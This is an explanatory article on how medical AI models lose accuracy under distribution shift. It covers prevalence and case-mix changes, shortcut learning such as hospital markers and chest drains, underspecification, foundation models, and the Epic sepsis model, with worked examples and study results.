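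These results are somewhat optimistic because the team used each left-out centre's actual resistance rate, whereas a hospital would have to estimate it from earlier patients. The correction also assumes that P(X given Y) is the same in both places, and the remaining error suggests that prevalence was not the only difference. Like other recalibration, the correction does not change the ranking of patients, so it cannot reverse a fall in AUROC. For example, the AUROC of a urine-culture model for the antibiotic vancomycin, trained only at Stanford, fell from 0.84 to 0.74 at a hospital in North Carolina, and the correction could not have helped.

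### When more of the cases are hard

A tool's total error also depends on its case mix. Suppose a tool misclassifies 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, and moves from a clinic where 5% of cases are hard to one where 40% are:

| 1,000 patients | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 easy, 50 hard | 19 | 15 | 3.4% |
| 600 easy, 400 hard | 12 | 120 | 13.2% |

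The error rate nearly quadruples, even though the tool is as accurate as before on each type of case. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) found that performance dropped considerably for patients with other illnesses and on lower-quality images. They argue that validation studies may not routinely record other illnesses or image quality. Without those records, nobody could calculate how the error rate would change.

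Lasko and colleagues point out that a tool's accuracy may also rise at a new site with more easy cases. They add that someone could exploit this to make a tool look better than it is, by filling a test set with patients who are obviously well.

The same calculation works for any set of features. If *x* is a patient's features and the loss is a score for each error (here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), then

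target risk = average over source patients of [*p*_target(*x*) / *p*_source(*x*) × loss]

"Risk" here means the tool's average loss, the source is where the test data came from, and the target is the place that will use the tool. Each easy case gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.95, or 0.63, and each hard case gets 0.40 / 0.05, or 8. A hospital can use the formula to estimate a tool's error rate from its own patients' features before it has recorded any outcomes.

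However, the estimate is less precise than the original. If the source test had 1,000 patients, the error rate for hard cases is based on only 15 errors among 50 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the new error rate would run from about 8% to 18%, while the original 3.4% was accurate to within about one percentage point.

A change in case mix may affect a model's AUROC or its calibration, depending on whether the model is used for diagnosis or prognosis. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains this by the direction of cause and effect. In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings, so a new case mix changes the prevalence of the disease but not P(X given Y), the probability of the findings given disease status. The AUROC stays the same, but the model becomes miscalibrated. In prognosis, the patient's features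 come before the outcome, so a new case mix changes the features but not P(Y given X), the probability of the outcome given those features. A well-calibrated model stays calibrated, but its AUROC can rise or fall.

By this argument, a fall in a prognostic model's AUROC at a new hospital may be harmless, while a loss of calibration is a reason to investigate. In published tests of cardiovascular models, van Amsterdam found that the AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the 1,170 tests he analysed were of diagnostic models, so this is weak support for the theory.

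### When reweighting fails

The reweighting formula works only if the source data include patients like those in the target. If a developer tested a tool only on adults, *p*_source(*x*) is zero for a child and the ratio is undefined, so reweighting the results cannot show how the tool performs on children.

A model also needs P(Y given X), the probability of an outcome given a patient's features, to be the same where it is used as where it was trained. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model that predicted which patients with pneumonia would survive with ordinary hospital care. Patients who also had asthma did well because doctors were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. The researchers hoped to use the model to choose patients who could safely stay at home. There, patients with asthma would be at much higher risk, even with the same features, because they would lose the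 care that had kept them alive.

Another problem, called selective labels, is that hospitals record many outcomes only for selected patients. For instance, doctors usually biopsy a mole only if it looks suspicious, so biopsied moles don't represent moles in general.

Suppose doctors in the clinic with 600 easy and 400 hard cases order the test that settles the diagnosis for 90% of the easy cases but only 30% of the hard ones, perhaps because the hard ones have vague symptoms. The records then contain 540 easy cases with about 11 errors and 120 hard cases with 36. The tool's error rate appears to be 7.1%, but the true rate is 13.2%. Dividing each tested patient's loss by the probability of being tested recovers the true rate, because each tested hard case then counts as about 3.3 patients.

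Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this correction with the earlier weights:

target risk = average over source patients of [*p*_target(*x*) / *p*_source(*x*) × *D* / *π*(*x*) × loss]

*D* is 1 if the hospital recorded the patient's outcome and 0 otherwise, and *π*(*x*) is the probability that the outcome is recorded for a patient with features *x*. The recommended method adds a model of the expected loss, which makes the estimate more stable.

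One study used US intensive-care records to test a combined method for estimating a model's error, which corrected for both selective testing and distribution shift. The model was trained at one hospital to predict abnormal blood results at three others. A result existed only if a doctor had ordered the test. For BNP, a marker of heart failure, the combined method estimated a significantly higher error at two of the hospitals than a method that corrected only for selective testing. Neither estimate can be checked, because the untested patients have no results. In simulations based on real patients' features, where the true error was known, the combined method had the least bias at all three hospitals.

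Weighting still relies on the records containing whatever influenced the doctor's decision. If doctors order a test because a patient looks grey but don't write that down, the weights will be wrong. When Ulichney and Coston simulated an unrecorded influence, every method they tried became biased. The same happened when they changed the relation between features and outcome. Neither problem can be detected from the source outcomes and target features alone.

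### Why the failure is silent

Any of these shifts can occur without the software stopping or displaying an error. Fernández-Narro and colleagues call it "silent failure" when a tool keeps producing predictions, with no warning, after its statistical assumptions no longer hold. A trained model is a fixed formula that returns a number for any input in the right format. Nothing tests whether the input resembles the training data unless the developers add a separate check.

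A predicted risk may look as precise as ever after a shift has made it wrong. In the prevalence example, the screen at the second clinic would still show 50% for a patient whose risk is 7.5%, because the developers fitted that probability to the first clinic's patients. In *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, Zhang and Li (2026) found that a standard model of patient records became worse at both ranking patients by risk and estimating that risk when tested at a hospital that had supplied no training data. Its AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.819, and the average gap between predicted and observed risk grew from 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points. Staff would need to collect patient outcomes to discover such a decline, and patients the tool had wrongly classified as well might never get the test that would reveal the error.

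### Two hospitals with different scanners

A hospital can measure how much its data differ from earlier data without knowing any outcomes, but this doesn't show how much accuracy the tool has lost. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) studied PathGen-CLIP, which compares a microscope image with two phrases, one describing tumour and the other normal tissue. It turns the two similarities into probabilities that always add up to 100%, so it would classify even an image of the wrong organ as tumour or normal.

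They tested it on lymph-node images from five hospitals. Images from three hospitals that shared a type of scanner served as the reference. The other two hospitals, sites 4 and 5, each used a different scanner. For each of these two sites, the researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images, half of them showing tumour, and compared the batches with the reference images using four measures of shift.

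| | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on two of the measures, relative to normal variation | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Shift on a third measure (Mahalanobis distance) | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | down about 0.25 | up about 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Change in average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1 | down 0.05 to 0.06 | up 0.09 to 0.12 |

The images from sites 4 and 5 had both shifted strongly, and by one measure site 5's had shifted twice as far, but the model lost accuracy only at site 4. A shift score measures any difference in the images, including colour differences that don't affect the model's decision. At site 4, the model's tumour probabilities for tumour and normal tissue moved towards 50% and overlapped, while at site 5 they stayed well apart.

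Guan and Zhou suggest monitoring the model's confidence, which they measured by how far its probabilities were from 50%. Confidence fell only at the site where accuracy fell, but there were only two new sites, and the 40 batches were repeated samples from them, not independent tests. All the batches were also half tumour. Where tumours are rare, the model would see more normal tissue and probably give more scores near zero, so its average confidence would rise while its PPV fell.

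### Tracing a loss of accuracy to its cause

A hospital that finds a drop in a model's accuracy needs to know the cause, because a new scanner and a change in how images are labelled need different remedies. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) try to estimate how much of the drop comes from image acquisition and how much from annotation. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

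Suppose a new scanner alone would lower accuracy by 4 points, new annotators alone by 6, and both together by 14. Adding the scanner first lowers accuracy by 4 points, while adding it after the annotators lowers accuracy by another 8 (14 minus 6). The scanner's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 6 points, which leaves 8 points for the annotators.

A hospital can rarely change one factor while holding the rest fixed, so the team estimated each factor's effect by reweighting the data, much as in the target-risk formula. They trained classifiers to distinguish old data from new and used the classifiers' output to estimate the weights.

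The researchers tested the method on models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using scans from 53 patients at four centres and outlines by seven annotators. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the model's outline and the annotator's. When a model trained on one annotator's outlines was tested on another's, differences in annotation accounted for an average drop of 7.4% and differences in image acquisition for 1.6%. When a model trained at three centres was tested at the fourth, acquisition accounted for 6.5% and annotation for 2.6%. In both cases, the method attributed most of the drop to the factor the researchers had deliberately changed.

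The individual estimates varied widely, with a spread of about 9 points around both of the larger averages. The method also requires a correct account of what causes what, and the team has not yet tested it on synthetic data where the true causes are known. Still, the distinction between acquisition and annotation matters because, if a drop comes entirely from annotation, the model may be drawing the same outlines as before while the new annotators draw theirs differently. In that case, patients might be no worse off, and a better scanner wouldn't help.

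### How physicians' accuracy changes with the setting

Physicians have some protection against distribution shift that a fixed model lacks. They can notice that an image looks odd, ask the patient a question or order another test. Lasko and colleagues note that a radiologist also wants to know who ordered a film, and why. Most of the tests in which AI outscored physicians limited how much physicians could investigate, so they may understate how well physicians handle unfamiliar cases.

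But physicians' accuracy also varies with the setting, and prevalence is one of the best-studied influences. Screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, while in a standard laboratory search task the target is present half the time, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether prevalence affects experts. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of cancers in the workload only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer.

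The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. False alarms were somewhat more common in the laboratory (27% compared with 20%), though that difference could be due to chance. The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings. The researchers argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate in the clinic, since people should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

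*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar pattern in Sweden. The study used mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 without, and compared the original screening decisions with those of new radiologists reading the same evenly split set. It also ran a commercial AI system, with a threshold that an earlier study had chosen to match radiologists' specificity in ordinary screening.

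| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, ordinary screening | 64% | 96% |
| Study radiologists, half the women with cancer | 84% | 67% |
| AI alone, fixed threshold | 69% | 96% |

The AI found more cancers than the original radiologists but far fewer than the study radiologists. A paper could therefore report that AI was better or worse than radiologists at finding cancer, depending on which group it used for comparison. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists flagged so many more cases because they gradually realised that cancer was common on the list and unconsciously lowered their threshold. The study radiologists were also different people from the original ones and lacked the patients' histories, but neither fact obviously explains the difference.

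Evans and colleagues also cite laboratory work in which prevalence did not change radiologists' AUROC. This fits a moving threshold, which would not affect the AUROC. Moving the threshold is sensible to some extent because, by the odds calculation, the same ambiguous shadow is less likely to be cancer when cancer is rare. But in screening, a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look, so radiologists may become more reluctant to flag a possible cancer than patients would want. A fixed model makes no such adjustment unless someone changes its threshold or corrects its probabilities.

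Making cancer seem more common does not easily solve this. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes experiments that added fake targets to a simulated screening task. In one, participants found more of the real targets, but the false alarm rate almost tripled to 20%, which the researchers considered too high for a screening service.

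## Models that rely on features that change between hospitals

A tool can lose accuracy at a new hospital even if it relies only on real signs of disease. Other tools fail because they have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the development data but isn't a sign of the disease. Researchers at Dartmouth Health showed how easily this happens by training simple neural networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients often drank beer. The networks achieved an AUROC of 0.73, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. A knee X-ray contains no reliable sign of beer drinking, so the networks must have used other differences between the images.

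### How training rewards a shortcut

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it to make fewer errors on past cases. Training therefore keeps any feature that reduces errors, regardless of why that feature correlates with the label.

Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia. A shadow on the lung appears in 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. Staff X-ray the weakest patients in bed, using a portable machine that stamps "PORTABLE" on the image. The stamp appears at the same rates as the shadow in the two groups, and within each group the shadow and the stamp occur independently. At a second hospital, 20% of patients also have pneumonia, but staff use the portable machine for a random half of all patients.

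| The model flags images with | Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy at hospital 1 | The same at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A shadow | 90%, 90%, 90.0% | 90%, 90%, 90.0% |
| A stamp | 90%, 90%, 90.0% | 50%, 50%, 50.0% |
| Both | 81%, 99%, 95.4% | 45%, 95%, 85.0% |

Training for accuracy at hospital 1 favours the model that requires both the shadow and the stamp, because it makes 46 errors while the shadow model makes 100. A held-out test set from hospital 1 would favour the same model, since the stamp is also associated with pneumonia in that set. The problem appears only at hospital 2, where the model that requires both misses 110 of the 200 ill patients and the shadow model misses 20.

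### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

The best-known early demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues. They trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then also tested it on images from a network of Indiana hospitals. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Part of this gap arose because the Mount Sinai labels counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

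| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model scored higher on the two hospitals together than on either one separately. This is possible because the AUROC is based on comparing pairs of ill and well patients. In roughly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined set, the ill patient was at Mount Sinai and the well patient was at NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, the AUROC was 0.861.

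The score of 0.931 therefore greatly overstated how well the model could separate ill from well patients within one hospital. The score fell to 0.815 in Indiana largely because the model lost that advantage. Models trained at just one of the two hospitals did no better in Indiana, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.725. All three Indiana figures are imprecise because the images there included only 39 pneumonia cases.

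To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the problem, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was 5% in every set, but the prevalence at each hospital varied between sets.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on the two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
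| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the two training hospitals differed, the better the model did on their patients and the worse it did in Indiana. The confidence intervals for Indiana overlap, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but it is much clearer that the gains at the training hospitals did not carry over.

A separate network could identify whether an image came from NIH or Mount Sinai with more than 99.9% accuracy. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network didn't need it. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

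Training and using a model at one hospital doesn't necessarily solve this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two locations used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%).

### COVID-19 detectors trained on two collections

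Many developers of COVID-19 detectors in 2020 took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical detector using 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites, and a large set of negative images from NIH. The detector did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

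Simpler networks did no better. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so the detector is unlikely to have failed merely because the Spanish patients had less visible disease.

The team then swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the model's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only about four in 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The 13.85 increase comes from a single pair of images, so it doesn't show how much markers usually matter.

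Signs of disease explained only part of the performance that remained in Spain. Patients' position in the image differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets, so a model could use it as a shortcut in either one. A good result in external validation therefore can't rule out a shortcut that both datasets share.

### Chest drains, surgical ink and hidden subgroups

Some shortcuts work at almost every hospital but fail for the patients who most need a diagnosis. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. The drain shows up clearly on later X-rays, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and it may then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

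In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found that a model trained on the NIH images detected pneumothorax better in patients who already had a chest drain. Its AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, compared with 0.87 overall. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, rather than on untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal.

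Hidden stratification is a difference in performance between subgroups that the labels don't distinguish. It can occur even when a model doesn't rely on a shortcut. A hip-fracture model had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which a radiologist is also more likely to miss. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they hardly affected the overall score.

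A radiologist discovered the drain problem by reviewing the model's mistakes. A simple algorithm that grouped similar images also helped. Drains were present in 84% of the images in a group with few errors and 17% in a group with many, though the same method revealed little in a collection of limb X-rays. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the subgroups in which models fail don't always match recorded details such as age and sex, so developers can't rely on comparing results by those details.

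Doctors often mark suspicious moles with surgical ink before removing them. The ink's effect on a model is easier to isolate, because researchers can photograph the same mole with and without it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested a melanoma detector approved for sale in Europe on 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas.

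| Image | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 benign moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| Ink on the skin | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms, although the moles had not changed. The team suggests that many of the melanomas in the training images had ink beside them. Cropped images produced fewer false alarms than uncropped images without ink, so something else in the surrounding skin may also have contributed to them.

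### Why equal test scores don't mean equal models

In the pneumonia example, the shadow model and the stamp model both scored 90% at hospital 1. They disagreed on 180 of the 1,000 patients, and each was right for 90 of those. A developer who saw only the hospital 1 scores would have had no reason to prefer either model, but at hospital 2 the shadow model scored 90% and the stamp model scored 50%.

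In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Which model the developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the model's starting values before training.

The team trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the random seed used in the final stage of training. The models had similar AUROCs on ordinary test images, but their AUROCs varied significantly more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the models had almost identical calibration on every camera type in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

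A similar test of ten skin-disease models found that accuracy varied more than chance would predict for one skin type, which made up about a fifth of the images. The researchers treat this result as exploratory. They tested several skin types, and the evidence for this one was fairly weak (p = 0.03).

If the training data alone had caused these failures, all ten models should have failed in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues therefore distinguish underspecification from cases in which the best model for the development data has to use a shortcut, like the stamp in the pneumonia example. Underspecification is easier to fix in one respect, because a model that works well in new settings may score just as highly on the original test. To find that model, developers need to test the candidates on other data that can distinguish them, such as images from a new camera.

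Underspecification also makes published models hard to check. DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that researchers often share instructions for building a model instead of the model itself, and that the same instructions can produce a range of models because training involves randomness.

### Whether newer and larger imaging models still do this

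Many recent imaging tools start from a foundation model, a large network that developers first train on huge numbers of unlabelled images and then adapt to a particular task. The first stage of training captures any difference between images, including differences in how laboratories stain and scan tissue. The model may therefore be sensitive to which hospital an image came from, even though its training images usually come from many hospitals.

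*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten pathology foundation models and found that all of them strongly encoded the hospital an image came from. The hospital was easier to predict from the models' representations than the tissue or cancer type. When a classifier built on these representations got the cancer type wrong, the error could be traced to images of other cancers from the same hospital.

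Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, tested 20 models and found that all of them relied on features that change between hospitals. According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, the hospital could be identified with 88% to 98% accuracy across 34 medical centres. In one case, a classifier labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal with high confidence because the tissue came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

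Models trained on more data do seem to be more robust. The researchers scored each model on a robustness index, which measures how far its representations reflect biology instead of the hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports scores from 0.463 to 0.877 and a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. Aignostics, which helped create the benchmark, also uses it to promote its own model, Atlas 2. This doesn't invalidate the results for the other 20 models, but an independent comparison would be more convincing evidence that Atlas 2 is better.

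*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that identifying the hospital from a model's representations doesn't prove that the model uses the hospital to make a diagnosis. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) argues that in brain MRI, the site can be identified even before a network has learned anything from brain scans. Sites differ in the people they recruit as well as in their scanners. The diagnostic errors that de Jong and colleagues traced to the hospital are stronger evidence of a shortcut than the high accuracy in identifying the hospital.

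The loss of accuracy can also be modest. In a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one scanning protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUROC on images from another (cited in Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*).

### Language models and altered exam questions

Language models can also learn patterns that go with the right answer in an exam but not in a clinic. Bedi and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions from MedQA with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model that had reached the diagnosis by reasoning should choose the new option, since the diagnosis was no longer listed. All six models did worse on the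 68 altered questions than on the originals.

| Model | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 |

Scores fell the least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason step by step like o1. The altered questions are also harder, which may explain some of the fall. Recognising a correct option takes less certainty than rejecting all the others, so physicians' scores might fall too.

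*Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), describes an automated tester built by a team that included MCML members. When a model answers a question correctly, the tester changes the question and tries again. It might add an irrelevant detail, such as having a patient with a skin rash mention their father's recent heart attack. Models that did well on the original questions often failed after such changes. Their advice and assessments of urgency also changed when the tester altered the patient's income or made the patient sound angry.

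These changes resemble moving an image-reading model to a new hospital, where the medical problem is the same but its surroundings differ. But because the tester keeps searching for a change that causes an error, its results show that weaknesses exist, but not how often they would affect ordinary patients.

Bedi and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, and MCML's summary doesn't name the models in its study. Neither source therefore shows how newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were compared with OpenEvidence, would do on altered questions. Exam patterns also probably don't explain why o1 outperformed physicians on unedited emergency records, since those records contained no answer options.

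### How much the remedies help

Removing the feature works well when developers know what it is and can separate it from the disease. Cropping out the ink reduced the melanoma detector's false alarms from 58 to three. Cropping would not have worked for the pneumonia model, because most regions of the X-ray revealed the hospital.

Another remedy is to collect the data differently. DeGrave's team told Physics World that each hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases, and that better data had improved their results far more than new network designs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this, finding that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. But the test covered only certain kinds of shortcut,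 and DeGrave's team found that models trained on images from a single Spanish region also performed poorly on images from elsewhere.

Training on data from more hospitals has had mixed results. The pneumonia model trained at two hospitals had the highest AUROC in Indiana, but there were only 39 cases there, so this could be chance. In other experiments, adding a hospital made a model less accurate for some groups of patients, even after researchers balanced disease prevalence between hospitals.

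Invariant training tries to stop a model from using the hospital at all. In Zhang and Li's version, the main model turns each patient's record into a set of numbers and predicts the outcome from them. A second network tries to identify the hospital from the same numbers. Training then minimises

prediction error + *γ* × (difference between hospitals in the best predictor) − *λ* × (second network's error)

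The last term rewards the main model for making the hospital hard to identify. The middle term penalises it if the best way to predict outcomes from the numbers differs between hospitals. Developers set the strength of these two terms by choosing *γ* and *λ*.

At a hospital that had supplied no training data, this raised the AUROC from 0.819 to 0.842, recovering half of the standard model's loss there. The average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 5.5 to 3.9 percentage points. Accuracy at the training hospitals did not fall. Researchers could still identify the hospital from the numbers 40% of the time, compared with 72% for the standard model. These results come from one new hospital, so the gain elsewhere could be larger or smaller.

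Developers can also adjust a foundation model after its original training. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains of 0.048 to 0.366 on the robustness index, while the models became only slightly worse at separating types of tissue. The scores tended to converge at about 0.9, so the weakest models gained most. Kömen and colleagues tried other corrections, which reduced but did not eliminate diagnostic errors caused by differences between hospitals.

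Methods that hide the source of the data cannot fix a dataset in which every positive case comes from one place and every negative case from another, because hiding the source would also hide which cases have the disease.

Even when invariant training is possible, it may remove useful information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that a scanner or hospital may be associated with real differences in prevalence or severity. Pneumonia was more common on Mount Sinai's wards than in its emergency department, and a physician would reasonably take that into account. In the example of 1,000 patients, using the stamp prevented 54 errors at hospital 1, and giving up that gain needs a good reason if the tool will only be used there.

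A site-specific feature can stop being useful if the hospital changes. If the hospital bought more portable machines and began using them for everyone, the stamp would lose its predictive value, as it did at hospital 2. Relying on chest drains is a problem even if nothing changes, because they raise the model's average score while hiding its poor performance on untreated patients. When a site-specific feature helps because it reflects local prevalence, a hospital can train the image model without the feature and use the odds formula to adjust the predicted risks. Staff can then see what prevalence the tool assumes and update it.

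## Sepsis alerts and data that record clinicians' own decisions

Almost every test, drug and transfer in a health record reflects a clinician's decision. A model trained on such records can therefore score well by detecting what clinicians already suspect or have done, much as the pneumothorax model detected chest drains. Alerts from such a model give clinicians little new information, and can be dangerous if clinicians use them to change the treatment that shaped the data.

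### Treatment and cost as hidden signals

The standard example is the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care.

Suppose their risk of death is 20% with ordinary care and 5% in intensive care, and 90% of them go to intensive care. These figures are invented, but they show the mechanism. The recorded death rate for patients with asthma is

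0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

If 11% of all pneumonia patients die and a model estimates a 6.5% risk of death for those with asthma, its prediction that they do better than average is correct as long as doctors keep treating them the same way. The estimate would be far too low for an asthma patient who was sent home.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the original team found the asthma pattern. The team's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team noticed the pattern only because a less accurate system produced written rules, including one that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they chose logistic regression instead because they had no way to tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example,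 might also have done well because doctors treated them aggressively.

Caruana and colleagues later analysed 14,199 of the patients with a method that plots the effect of each feature on risk. Asthma still appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, also had lower risk. Doctors tend not to order this test for patients who look well, so a missing result partly reflected the doctor's opinion. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) found that recorded risk also jumps at particular levels of blood urea nitrogen. Without treatment, risk would probably rise smoothly, so the jumps suggest that doctors change treatment at those levels.

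The label can cause the same kind of problem. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The score's developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. It predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing the score against recorded costs would not have revealed the problem, because those costs reflected the unequal care.

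### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Epic Systems, whose record software many US hospitals use, released a sepsis model in 2018. Version 1 combined information from the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, updated about every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

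Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
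| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert for 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its PPV was 12%.

The model would be most useful for patients whose doctors were slow to act. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics by three hours after onset. These were 7% of all patients with sepsis, not 7% of the patients clinicians had missed, as *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich, 2021) describes them. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients without an alert received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who had neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The model flagged 183 of the roughly 870 patients with delayed treatment, or about one in five.

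Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. It also pointed out that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

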